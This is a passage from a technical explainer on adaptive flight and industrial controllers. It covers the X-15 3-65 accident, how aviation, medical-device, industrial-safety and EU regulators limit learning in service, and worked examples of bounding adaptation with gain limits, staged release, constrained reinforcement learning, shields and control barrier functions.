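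The electrical noise had stopped eight seconds before Adams reported the spin. The gains had been too low, but now they all rose to the maximum, because his large commands and the fast rotation masked the oscillation that should have held them down. About ten seconds into the spin, a circuit designed to detect a broken gyroscope disconnected a working one because it measured a rotation of more than 20 degrees per second. This removed the yaw damping, again without any indication to the pilot.

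The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, upside down and diving. The thickening air made the tail surfaces more effective, so the pitch gain needed to fall quickly, but it stayed too high. Seven seconds later the surfaces began to swing through 20 degrees at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. Adams could no longer control pitch or roll effectively. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after the oscillation began, and he died.

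### Two explanations

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky asked whether a modern adaptive controller would have saved the aircraft. They first simulated a typical high-altitude mission of the X-15 with the MH-96, representing the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface after 80 seconds. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, left its planned path and went into a spin, and the gain system oscillated much as it had in 1967. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing rocking or the recovery from the spin.

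They then replaced the MH-96 with a controller whose design takes account of the limits of each control surface. It separates the tracking error e into a part caused by surfaces that have reached their limits, e_Δ, and the rest. It learns only from the rest:

e_u = e − e_Δ

If the aircraft rotates 5 degrees per second too slowly, and 3 of those are due to a control surface that has reached its limit, the controller subtracts the 3 and adjusts its parameters in response to the remaining 2. Without the subtraction, it would keep strengthening commands that the surface could not carry out. Another term in the learning rule keeps the parameters within a chosen bound. With the same fault, this controller completed the simulated mission with little loss of performance.

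Dydek and colleagues' simulation is not enough to support their conclusion that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. It tested one kind of fault, a loss of effectiveness, the kind the new controller was designed to handle. They worked from the radio transcript, without the flight recordings. Thompson and Welsh, who published data from the flight, describe a different fault, in which the noise on the flight controls mainly lowered the gains.

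The model also leaves out the reaction-control rockets, so it cannot represent them switching off automatically in near-vacuum. Its only inputs are the engine, the two tail surfaces and the rudder. A simple automatic controller replaces the pilot, so the model does not include the possibility of a pilot misreading a display.

Even in the simulation, better adaptation may not explain all of the improvement. The new controller measures more of the aircraft's motion than the MH-96 did, and it builds on a fixed controller that the team tuned at ten points along the planned path. Their later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), is worded more cautiously and discusses how the controller and the aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

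*The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) uses reconstructed flight data and a whole-system analysis to trace the loss to failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments, which affected the aircraft's motion and the pilot's decisions. Barshi and colleagues' presentation on the human factors traces the loss further back, to managers who did not require environmental tests of experimental equipment because the equipment was not considered critical to flight.

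Barshi and colleagues also criticise ground control. The data from the aircraft became erratic one minute after launch. One controller noticed that the aircraft's reported altitude and speed disagreed with the radar, and another reported that Adams was having a control problem. The flight controller still kept telling Adams that he was doing well, and last did so 36 seconds before Adams reported the spin. They believe the flight could very likely have been saved if ground control had aborted it when the first malfunctions appeared. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the accident board later recommended installing a heading indicator in the control room, so the controllers may not have been able to see the drift in heading.

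The board also treated vertigo as a contributing factor. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres, but this leaves open whether it affected him after the peak.

They still attribute the final break-up to the oscillation the MH-96 produced, and think Adams would probably have prevented that by disengaging the controller when he changed to the second stick, as he was supposed to. The two groups therefore agree about what caused the break-up but disagree about how much a better controller would have changed. A better controller could have prevented the oscillation in the dive. Whether it could have prevented the spin depends on the rockets and the display, which Dydek and colleagues did not include in their simulation.

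### What one accident can prove

The flight shows that an adaptive rule can fail in opposite directions within four minutes. The controller set its gains too low during electrical noise and too high after the noise stopped. Both errors occurred because the controller estimated its stability from a single signal, which other things could add to or hide. Thompson and Welsh write that the system worked as designed, but that the design had not accounted for this combination of conditions.

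They list several changes that could have prevented the final instability without removing the adaptation, including faster servos and separate surfaces for pitch and roll. They still hold the adaptive feature partly responsible, because it was supposed to work despite such practical limitations.

The accident can't show that adaptive control was more dangerous than fixed gains. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only aerospace flight accident in which a crew died on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. The MH-96 flew on 65 of the 199 X-15 flights, so if every flight had been equally risky, the programme's one fatal accident had about a one in three chance of happening on an adaptive flight. The flights were probably not equally risky, because NASA considered the X-15-3 the better aircraft for leaving the atmosphere.

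It is also weak evidence about neural networks. The MH-96 adjusted one gain for each of three axes and did not build a model of the aircraft, so it could not forget rare conditions or learn from a false record.

### Adaptive flight after the X-15

Adaptive flight control continued after the crash. Thompson and Welsh reported in 1970 that operational aircraft were flying with it, although they named none and doubted that those aircraft needed it. The fixed-gain X-15s had handled satisfactorily at more than six times the speed of sound. They suggested that designers could switch between several fixed levels if a single gain was not enough. Engineers can test each of those levels before the first flight, which is impossible for a gain that the controller works out in the air.

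NASA later tested neural networks that adapted in flight on a modified F-15. When engineers simulated a jammed tail surface, adaptation generally improved control in pitch, but the pilots tended to set off oscillations in roll. A follow-up series of adaptive flight tests ended in January 2011.

A more limited design came closer to regular use. VanZwieten, Gilligan and colleagues, in *In-Flight Suppression of an Unstable F/A-18 Structural Mode*, describe an adaptive component in the flight control system of the Space Launch System, NASA's large rocket. It multiplies the gain of a fixed baseline controller to help in extreme conditions outside the expected range. At a multiplier of 1, the rocket flies on the baseline controller alone.

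NASA tested this component on an F/A-18 fighter. Engineers deliberately added a filter that made the airframe prone to large bending oscillations, and the adaptive controller suppressed them. This was the first time an adaptive controller had done so on an aircraft with a pilot on board. The component has to handle much less than the MH-96 did, because engineers can analyse the baseline controller in advance.

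### Why certification is difficult

Before a new controller can be used on passenger flights, its developers have to convince a regulator that it is safe. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2016 report *Verification of Adaptive Systems* addresses this problem for software that can change its behaviour while it runs.

Dydek (2007), in *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, explains why the measures flight control engineers usually rely on, such as the gain margin, do not apply to a controller that is still adapting. These measures assume a linear system, in which doubling the input doubles the output. An adaptive controller is linear only after its parameters have settled. While they are changing, its response depends on what has just happened.

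The margins matter most while parameters are changing. This happens during demanding manoeuvres, when an aircraft is more likely to meet large disturbances or set off vibrations that its designers left out of the model. Dydek proposes numerical margins for this phase, but calls the lack of accepted guarantees the main obstacle to using adaptive control in aerospace.

Learning in flight also increases the number of controllers to test. One set of tests covers an airline's 200 aircraft if they all use the same frozen controller. But if each aircraft learns from its own flights, the airline soon has 200 different controllers, and testing one gives little evidence of how the others will behave.

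### The present texts

Aviation standards separate learning before approval from learning in operation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, which sets standards for aviation electronics in Europe, call these offline and online learning in a joint report published as AIR6988 and ER-022. They restricted the first edition of the resulting standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, to models that are trained on examples with known correct answers (supervised learning) and then frozen.

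How a controller was trained does not determine whether it keeps learning in flight. A controller trained by reinforcement learning can be entirely frozen in service, like the program that learned Gran Turismo in simulation, while one trained by supervised learning could in principle keep learning in the air. A regulator can therefore accept reinforcement learning as a way of developing a controller and still forbid any learning in flight.

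EASA, the European aviation regulator, published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. The guidance covers software that assists people (Level 1) or works with them under human oversight (Level 2). It limits the use of machine learning according to how critical the function is, and leaves reinforcement learning for a later issue.

EASA (2026) released a draft of that later issue, Proposed Issue 03, on 3 June and asked for comments by 12 August. The draft adds guidance on reinforcement learning and on Level 3 (advanced automation), in which the human user may be remote or absent. The levels describe how much a system does without a person, not whether it learns in service, so a Level 3 system can be frozen and a Level 1 adviser could learn every day.

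The addition of reinforcement learning is therefore compatible with the offline-only rule for certified operation that Halldale reported, and it does not indicate that aircraft will soon be allowed to learn in flight.

That rule fits the agency's reasoning about evidence. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) states that a machine-learning model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it. If a controller learned in flight, every flight would become part of its development, and to approve it the regulator would have to assess data that did not yet exist.

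A frozen controller still needs monitoring. The same paper lists configuration control and performance monitoring as parts of assurance, and suggests that authorities ask how an operator will detect drift in the data after deployment. It warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and calls for workable alerts, override and recovery. Adams could have switched his rockets on by hand or reduced the gain, but nothing in the cockpit indicated that he needed to.

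EASA's guidance on learning is not yet binding. The agency's first formal proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07 of 10 November 2025, sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. The September paper lists that proposal and the draft of Issue 03 among the agency's recent work, but mentions neither a final Issue 03 nor a second proposal.

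## How do medicine, industrial safety standards and EU law limit learning in service?

Under EASA's proposal, an aircraft's model stays frozen until its developers release a new one. By contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices before sale, lets manufacturers request approval for future changes together with the device, provided they specify what will change and how they will test each new version. EU law has a similar exception for AI that keeps learning. The main industrial safety standard is older than both and restricts learning software much more.

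### From locked algorithms to planned changes

The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, distinguishes locked algorithms from adaptive ones. A locked algorithm, like a frozen controller, doesn't change with use, so the same scan always gets the same result. An adaptive algorithm keeps learning, so the same scan could get a different result after an update.

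The paper divides adaptation into two stages. The algorithm first learns how to change, for example from new cases in its training data, and the update follows when the new version goes into use. A manufacturer can run a test between the two stages, but a controller that changes its parameters at every measurement leaves no time for one.

Under the existing rules, a manufacturer had to submit a new application to FDA if a software change created a risk of significant harm, altered a safeguard against such harm, or significantly affected the device's clinical performance. Because learning is meant to change performance, every successful update could need its own application, and a device that improved daily might need hundreds a year. The machine-learning software that FDA had authorised by 2019 was typically locked.

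The agency warned that its proposal might require new legal powers, and Congress granted them in December 2022. A manufacturer no longer needs a new application for a change that follows a plan FDA has already authorised. FDA's non-binding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), explains what such a plan should contain when the device uses AI.

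The August 2025 edition of FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* keeps the plan's three parts: a description of the changes, a method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

### What a change control plan contains

The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the manufacturer expects from it. In the 2024 edition, FDA recommends that the list be limited to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A manufacturer might plan to retrain the model on data from more patients of the same kind, accept images from another brand of scanner, or improve results for a group of patients for whom it had too little data. The changes must stay within the device's intended use.

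The description also states how often the device will be updated, whether software or people will carry out the updates, and whether every device will receive the same one. Some plans may allow different versions at different hospitals. This raises the same difficulty as letting each aircraft in an airline's fleet learn from its own flights. FDA asks the manufacturer to explain which local conditions justify a local change.

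The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release the update. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria before it knows the results, and keeps the test data away from the people and software that develop the model. If a new version fails, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave that change out, unless it can trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

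The impact assessment covers the risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. Suppose a manufacturer plans to retrain a patient monitor's alarm model and support a new brand of sensor. Each change may be acceptable on its own, but the retrained model could rely on a detail of the signal that the new sensor measures differently. For software that controls hardware, the FDA also expects tests of how the hardware behaves after the change.

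### Taking a patient monitor through the plan

FDA illustrates the process with hypothetical devices, including intensive care software that monitors a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient starts to become unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The plan requires a significant reduction, and sensitivity (the share of real events the software detects) must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's.

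The guidance uses letters in place of numbers, so suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is 2 percentage points. The manufacturer must then show that the new version's sensitivity is above 88%. If the new version detects 905 of 1,000 real events, its measured sensitivity is 90.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 88.7% to 92.3%. The whole interval is above 88%, so the new version passes this part of the test.

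If the manufacturer had only 200 events and the software detected 181 of them, the measured sensitivity would again be 90.5%, but the interval would start at about 86.4%. The version would fail because the test was too small to rule out a serious loss.

This is a problem for any controller that retrains every night. A night's operation supplies plenty of ordinary data but few or no rare emergencies, so an automatic test would have to reuse the same recorded emergencies. Reuse weakens the test. If a worthless update has a 5% chance of passing and the software independently tries a new one each night, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will pass within 20 nights. The guidance asks manufacturers how they will prevent repeated testing from leaking information about the test data into development.

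It also calls for comparing each update with both the original device and the most recent version. If each update had to stay within 2 points of only the previous version, five updates could lower the sensitivity from 90% to 80% without failing a test. The comparison with the original prevents this decline.

The law has a similar protection for devices that reach the market by showing substantial equivalence to an existing one. The manufacturer must compare the new device with the existing device as it was before any changes under the existing device's plan. A competitor therefore can't use an update as its baseline if FDA never reviewed that update individually. Once FDA has cleared the updated version in a later application, that version can also serve as a baseline.

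If the retrained monitor meets all the criteria, the manufacturer doesn't need to ask FDA again. It updates the labelling, informs users and records the change.

### When a device needs a new application

In another version of the monitor example, retraining unexpectedly enables the model to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer would like to advertise this ability, but the plan did not include it and contains no method for testing predictions of a future state. The FDA would require a new application, even though the ability might help patients.

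A change can also be in the plan and still need a new application. In another example, software recommends ventilator settings, which a healthcare provider then enters. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model for patients with a particular condition at particular sites. The manufacturer needs no new application if it follows the protocol, checks the new recommendations against patient outcomes and adverse events, and installs the update only at the sites concerned. But if it has to use a different reference standard (the measure used to judge which answers are right) from the one in the protocol, it needs a new application regardless of the new results, because the agreed test no longer applies.

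A manufacturer will generally also need a new application to alter the plan itself. Otherwise it could authorise any change by first rewriting the rules for changes. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a legal alert by Brown and Szewczyk (2025), notes that the August 2025 edition also covers when a change needs a new submission and includes a flowchart for deciding this.

If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device would generally be "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the agency can then seek to seize it or obtain an injunction.

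Through the plan, FDA approves a procedure for producing and testing new values of v in the triple (c, g, v), rather than a list of every set of parameters that the model may have. The plan can also cover some changes to g. In an example about software that examines skin lesions, the manufacturer may add new smartphones if their cameras meet a minimum specification and performance remains equivalent. Adding a thermal camera falls outside the plan and requires a new application.

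### Changes that software makes by itself

The 2024 guidance covers both automatic updates, which FDA also calls continuous learning, and updates that involve a human decision. The consultancy StarFish Medical reports that the 2025 edition still covers both.

However, the agency commits only to considering plans for automatic updates. It notes that they add complexity, and suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails" on the range of updates. It also recommends that manufacturers discuss such plans with its reviewers before applying. There is no general limit on how far or how fast a model may change, so reviewers will judge each device by its risks and benefits.

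The acceptance criteria apply to automatic updates too. A device that updates itself would therefore have to test each new version on protected data and reject any that fail, without an engineer reviewing the results. The guidance includes questions about how manufacturers will confirm that safety features such as alarms still work after an update, how they will watch for new hazards, and whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version.

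None of the FDA's six hypothetical devices updates its own model. One, an ultrasound system, automatically adjusts the scanner's settings during imaging, but the manufacturer retrains the model separately.

There is little experience to show how well this approach works. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* describes a research letter by Patryk Dabek of Washington University and colleagues, who examined AI-enabled devices between 2023 and 2025. They found that most manufacturers were not using these plans, which they call a "missed opportunity". FDA published its final guidance only in December 2024, so many of the devices may have come too early to benefit from it. Even so, the low use means that FDA's framework is stronger evidence of what a regulator will accept on paper than of how safely devices change in hospitals.

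Generative AI may strain the framework further. According to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an FDA discussion paper issued in August 2026 notes that such devices may keep changing after deployment. The paper raises the possibility of monitoring both the product and its foundation model, the large general-purpose model on which the manufacturer builds the product. A supplier could change the foundation model while the manufacturer's own software stayed the same. The paper is open for comment until 19 October 2026 and does not set policy.

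Infrastructure operators could borrow much of this method, but testing would be harder for them. The FDA says test data should generally come from several sites that did not supply training data. A manufacturer of monitors can get such data from other hospitals, but a city has only one water network, and records from another city's network would describe a different system.

### Safety integrity levels in industry

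Many industrial plants follow IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that carry out safety functions, or a related standard for their own industry. A safety function is a protective action, such as stopping a compressor when its pressure gets too high. The standard assigns each function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, depending on how much risk the function must remove.

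For a function needed no more than once a year, the level sets a range for the average probability that the function fails when needed. Functions that are needed more often or run continuously have limits on dangerous failures per hour instead.

IEC 61508-3, the part of the standard on software, rates design techniques at each level, and two of them are relevant to self-learning controllers. The ratings below are from the second edition (2010).

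| Level | Probability of failure when needed | AI for fault correction | Dynamic reconfiguration |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | No recommendation either way | No recommendation either way |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Not recommended | Not recommended |

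Where the standard rates the technique "not recommended", a developer may still use it but must justify it during safety planning and get the assessor's agreement. At SIL 1 the standard leaves the choice to the developer.

The two entries also cover less than their names suggest. AI for fault correction means using AI to help a safety system predict and respond to faults. Dynamic reconfiguration means moving a system's tasks onto working hardware after another part has failed. The entries therefore apply only by analogy to a neural network that learns to save energy in a cooling plant. The analogy is closest when a controller can rearrange the computers that run its own safety functions.

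The standard's procedure for changing software is probably a greater obstacle to learning in service. Someone has to request and authorise each change, and engineers have to analyse its effect on safety. If the change affects safety, they return to the appropriate stage of development and repeat the checks from there. A safety function that altered its own parameters would skip these steps. IEC 61508 has no close equivalent of the FDA's plan, under which one approval covers a series of later versions.

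### Learning outside the safety function

Plant designers can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping the learning controller separate from the safety functions. The controller then adjusts the plant to save energy, while a fixed protective system stops the compressor if the pressure gets too high. This arrangement is sensible, but the controller can still affect safety by changing how often the protective system has to act.

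Suppose the protective system fails one time in 200 when needed, which is within the range for SIL 2. Under the old controller, the pressure reaches the limit once every ten years on average, so the system should fail to stop a dangerous event about once in 2,000 years. The learning controller learns to run the plant closer to the limit because this uses less electricity, and the pressure now reaches the limit once a year. The expected interval between dangerous events that the system fails to stop falls to 200 years, although the protective system itself has not changed.

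*Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024), a technical report by the standards bodies ISO and IEC, takes account of this kind of indirect effect. It distinguishes between AI that is part of a safety function, AI outside the function that can still affect safety, and AI separated well enough that it can't. It also considers how fully existing safety standards can cover a given AI technology. Developers may be able to fill any gaps with other methods, but for some technologies no adequate set of methods is known.

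The technical report offers information but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to turn this work into requirements with guidance and examples. IEC has also been preparing a third edition of IEC 61508, so engineers should check the ratings above against the edition that applies to their project.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, prohibits some uses of AI and places its strictest obligations on high-risk systems. High-risk systems include AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

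It can be hard to tell whether a self-learning controller counts as a safety component. The Act's general definition includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, which could easily cover the main controller of a power grid. But the Act's introductory text describes the safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect it directly and that it does not need in order to function, such as water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm control in cloud computing centres. On that narrower reading, the grid's main controller might fall outside the category because the grid can't function without it. An energy-saving controller in an office building would probably fall outside it on either reading, unless its failure could endanger someone.

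Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which possibly biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. Developers must also deal with any loops that remain. The data network whose extra capacity attracted extra traffic had such a loop. The article sets no numerical limit, so a developer would have to decide how strongly traffic may respond to added capacity and defend that choice.

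The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it or putting it into service, and again after a substantial modification. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change that affects compliance and that the provider did not plan in the original assessment, or one that alters the system's intended purpose.

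Under Article 43, changes to a learning system and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider fixed them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. A provider can't list parameters that a network has yet to learn, so the documentation would probably have to specify the learning method, the range of permitted behaviour and the performance that every version must reach, much as an FDA plan does.

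The FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, whereas for critical infrastructure in the EU, the provider normally carries out the assessment without an outside body. The company that wants to make the changes is therefore the first to judge whether they are narrow enough, although authorities can investigate and intervene later.

Both of the Act's rules on modification also concern changes to the AI system, not to the plant. A controller that opens a bypass valve without changing its own parameters has probably not modified itself in the legal sense, although it has changed the plant's configuration. The assessment would cover such changes only if the provider's documentation included the permitted plant configurations.

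The Act also requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. Under amendments that took effect in July 2026, the duties for high-risk systems apply to critical infrastructure from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products covered by certain other EU safety laws from 2 August 2028.

### The regimes compared

The table describes what each regime accepts in advance. The aviation row reflects EASA's proposals.

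| Regime | What may change after approval | Who decides in advance | Evidence needed | What triggers a new approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Nothing in flight, only new versions trained offline | The regulator | Evidence about the data, the learning process and the resulting model | A newly trained version |
| US medical devices | Changes in an authorised plan, possibly including automatic ones | FDA | Tests that meet the plan's criteria, with records the manufacturer keeps | A significant change outside the plan, a departure from its method, or a change to the plan |
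| Industrial safety functions under IEC 61508 | Software changes that pass through the modification procedure | The organisation responsible for the system, subject to independent assessment | An analysis of the change's impact and repeated checks | Any change that affects the safety function |
| Critical infrastructure under the EU AI Act | Changes the provider fixed and documented in advance | Normally the provider itself | Technical documentation and the provider's own assessment | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new intended purpose |

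## How can adaptation be kept within bounds, and what do the bounds guarantee?

A plan for future changes, such as the one a device maker submits to the FDA, sets limits that the learning software must stay within. Engineers can limit the values the controller learns, the release of each new version, the actions the controller carries out, or the conditions under which it stays in control. Each limit depends on an assumption about the plant, and a controller that rearranges the plant can make that assumption false.

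### Limiting what the controller learns

The gain in the water tank failed because its learning rule could only raise it. The simplest repair is leakage, an extra term that pulls the gain back down in proportion to its size:

dk/dt = g × x² − s × k

where s sets the strength of the pull. The error still settles near d/k, where d is the steady inflow that the controller has to cancel, so the two terms balance when

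k³ = g × d² / s

With g = 1, d = 1 and s = 0.001, the gain settles at 10 and the error at 0.1. The loop is stable because this gain is below its limit of 15.7. With s = 0.0001, the gain would have to reach 21.5 to settle, and the loop would fail before then.

The choice of s is therefore safe only for a particular inflow and delay. If the inflow doubles, the balance point moves to 15.9, just past the limit. If a reconfiguration brings in a slower valve that doubles the delay to 0.2 seconds, the limit falls to 7.9, so the gain of 10 is no longer safe.

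A designer can also pause learning whenever the error is small, or put a hard cap on the gain. The table shows the value at which the gain would settle under each rule.

| Rule | Original tank (limit 15.7) | Inflow doubles (limit 15.7) | Delay doubles (limit 7.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage with s = 0.001 | 10, stable | 15.9, unstable | 10, unstable |
| Pause when the error is below 0.1 | 10, stable | 20, unstable | 10, unstable |
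| Cap of 12 | 12, stable | 12, stable | 12, unstable |
| Cap of 7 | 7, stable | 7, stable | 7, stable |

Pausing learning when the error is below 0.1 fails with the larger inflow, because the error doesn't fall that low until the gain reaches 20. With the longer delay, the pause makes matters worse, because the growing swings push the error above 0.1 and learning starts again. A cap on the gain holds for any inflow. To cover the longer delay as well, the cap has to be low enough for the worst arrangement of the plant, which makes the tank's error about 70% larger than it would be with a cap of 12.

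Leakage causes a different problem on a plant that needs control to stay stable. Suppose deviations grow by themselves unless the gain is above 2. In calm conditions the error is close to zero, so the learning term disappears and the leakage lowers the gain from 10 to 2 in about 27 minutes. Small deviations then grow until they are large enough to push the gain back up. The deviations shrink, and the leakage starts to lower the gain again. This cycle is one way to produce the bursts that researchers found in systems with leakage. Pulling the gain towards 5 instead of zero prevents them, provided that 5 is a safe gain in every arrangement of the plant.

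A cap on the parameters of a deep neural network provides little information about what the controller will do, so pausing its learning is more practical.

Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, in *How Reinforcement Learning Systems Fail and What to do About It*, tested a form of it on a simulated web service. A program forwarded requests to ten servers and, if a reply took too long, sent a duplicate to another server. A shorter wait before sending the duplicate helps more slow requests but adds load. A reinforcement-learning controller chose the waiting time every half second, while the traffic switched between three workloads taken from a real company's records.

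The software identifies a workload by its arrival rate and the size of its jobs, and keeps a separate policy for each one. Each policy explores for a fixed period when its workload first appears, then stops. When workloads changed slowly, the separate policies retained what they had learned about old workloads much better than a single policy did. They still performed well when the software misidentified 10% of the workloads. A controller that had explored only during its first workload could not handle the others.

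Hamadanian and colleagues assume that training cannot affect how the environment changes. A controller that changes the infrastructure it manages breaks this assumption. Its actions could create a new environment, which would set off another round of exploration and possibly further changes.

### Limiting when an update takes effect

A bad update does no harm until it controls the plant, so operators can first run the new version in shadow, as with the hotel's valve controller. Over 30 days, a controller that decides every five minutes makes 8,640 choices. If none of them breaks a limit, the true rate of bad choices is probably below about 3 in 8,640 (the usual 95% bound). Even if the month was typical and the choices were independent, that bound still allows about one bad choice every ten days.

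Shadow running also never shows how the plant would respond to the new version's actions. If the new version were in control, each action would change the state from which it chose the next one. In a shadow run, it makes every choice from a state that the old version produced. The test can therefore detect obviously wrong actions, but not actions that look reasonable individually and together cause problems.

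Staged release tests the plant's response on a few plants at a time. Suppose an operator has 100 similar buildings and the new version has a fault that appears on average once in 50 building-weeks. A first stage of one building for one week has a 2% chance of revealing the fault, and a second stage of 20 buildings for two weeks has about a 55% chance. The fault therefore gets through both stages about 44% of the time, and after full release it appears on average twice a week across the 100 buildings.

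A staged release limits how many plants a fault can reach before someone notices it, assuming the fault appears during the trial. It needs many similar plants. A city with one water network could instead limit how much the new version may change at first, for example by letting it move set points by no more than 1 °C. A good result would then be evidence only about moves that small.

A rate limit slows the change from one version to the next. If the gain in the original tank could rise by no more than 1 an hour, it would still reach the unstable value, but in nearly 15 hours instead of 22 minutes. This gives an operator or a monitor time to react, but it helps only if one of them is watching the right quantity. The limit also delays adaptation to a sudden fault.

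Rolling back a controller's parameters does not restore the plant's earlier configuration, and the controller may soon relearn the same mistake. Suppose it learned from a week of thermostat commands that never arrived, and the operator then restores the earlier parameters. If the false records stay in the training data, the nightly update will learn the same mistake again. Operators therefore need to save the training data and the plant's configuration along with the parameters, and to remove the faulty records before learning resumes. These steps do not reverse physical effects such as an overheated server or a worn compressor.

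### Average costs and individual actions

Under all these methods, the version in charge can still choose a dangerous action. Constrained reinforcement learning, which includes the CPO method from the robot experiments, is meant to prevent this by keeping a policy's expected total safety cost within a set limit.

A limit on average violations can still allow long ones. If the budget permits an average of three overheated five-minute steps a day, a policy can avoid overheating the room for nine days, overheat it for 30 steps (two and a half hours) on the tenth, and still meet the budget exactly.

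The budget may also give little protection while the controller is still learning. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, counted failures in the first 100 training episodes on four simulated tasks, ending an episode as soon as the system crossed a safety limit. CPO failed in 8 episodes on average when it controlled blood sugar with insulin, and in 22 when it balanced a pole on a cart. It failed in 72 on a harder blood-sugar task with two hormones, and in all 100 on a chemical reactor. Such a method has no model of the plant, so it has to observe failures before it can learn how bad they are. Practice in an approximate simulator reduced the failures but did not eliminate them.

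A shield is a safety filter that replaces any action that breaks a rule. Many shields use a fixed threshold. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, argues that this is brittle, since a gap that is wide enough in light traffic may be too small in dense traffic. His shield calculates the threshold at each step from whatever remains of the budget:

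allowed cost = (remaining budget ÷ remaining steps) × context factor

The context factor is at most 1 and falls when traffic becomes dense or changes quickly. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the first action may use up to 0.1. If the controller has used 8 by the halfway point, each action may use only 2/50 = 0.04, or 0.02 if the context factor is 0.5.

The formula also raises the allowance when the controller uses little of its budget. If it uses none for 90 steps, the next action may use up to 10/10 = 1, ten times the original allowance. The total stays within the budget because no action can use more than what remains, but enforcing a limit that the plant must never cross would also require a fixed ceiling on each action.

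The guarantee has two conditions: the estimate of each action's cost must be accurate, and an action below the threshold must always exist. Tomashevskiy tested the shield on one learned policy in four driving simulations, each with four levels of change in the traffic. The average collision rate fell from 0.0822 to 0.0069. The results for merging onto a motorway were less regular:

| Change in traffic | Collision rate without shield | Collision rate with shield |
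|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1000 | 0.0005 |
| Mild | 0.1231 | 0.0084 |
| Average | 0.1992 | 0.0191 |
| High | 0.0254 | 0.0198 |

The shield made little difference at the highest level of change. The unshielded car crashed less often at that level than at any other, which is unexpected if more change is meant to make driving harder, and the standard deviation of its collision rate there (0.083) was over three times the rate. In all four simulations, the shielded car crashed more often under high change than under none. The experiment gives good evidence that shielding helped in these simulations, but almost no evidence that adapting the threshold did, because it had no shield with a fixed threshold for comparison.

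### A barrier that depends on its model

A control barrier function is a quantity h that is positive while the plant is safe and zero at the limit. At each step, a safety filter allows h to shrink by no more than a set fraction, so the controller may approach the limit but has to slow down as it gets closer.

Take a server room that must stay at or below 27 °C, so that h = 27 − T. With the cooling set to u, the temperature rises each minute by

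0.5 − 0.1 × u

Suppose the filter lets the controller use a fifth of the remaining margin per minute. At 26 °C the margin is 1, so the temperature may rise by at most 0.2 per minute, which requires u to be at least 3. If the learning controller proposes u = 1 to save electricity, the filter changes it to 3. At 27 °C no rise is permitted, so u has to be at least 5. Below 24.5 °C the filter never intervenes, because the temperature would rise by only 0.5 per minute without cooling. If the controller always picks the smallest permitted u from 26 °C onwards, the margin shrinks from 1 to 0.8, 0.64 and so on, but never reaches zero.

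This proof holds whatever the controller has learned, so it is far more useful for a neural network than a cap on the parameters. It still depends on an accurate thermometer, enough cooling capacity and a correct equation for the room.

Suppose the controller reroutes the chilled water and halves the cooling effect, so the true rise is 0.5 − 0.05u. At 27 °C the filter still accepts u = 5, and the temperature rises by 0.25 °C. Above the limit the filter requires more cooling, but always too little. If u can go up to 10, the room settles at 29.5 °C. If u cannot exceed 8, the temperature keeps rising by 0.1 °C every minute even at full cooling. In both cases the filter would report that every action up to 27 °C had passed its check.

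A cautious engineer could design the filter to assume the halved effect from the start. The filter would then require u to be at least 6 at 26 °C and 10 at 27 °C. These limits are safe in both arrangements, but they waste electricity while the water takes its normal route.

### Safety when the model may be wrong

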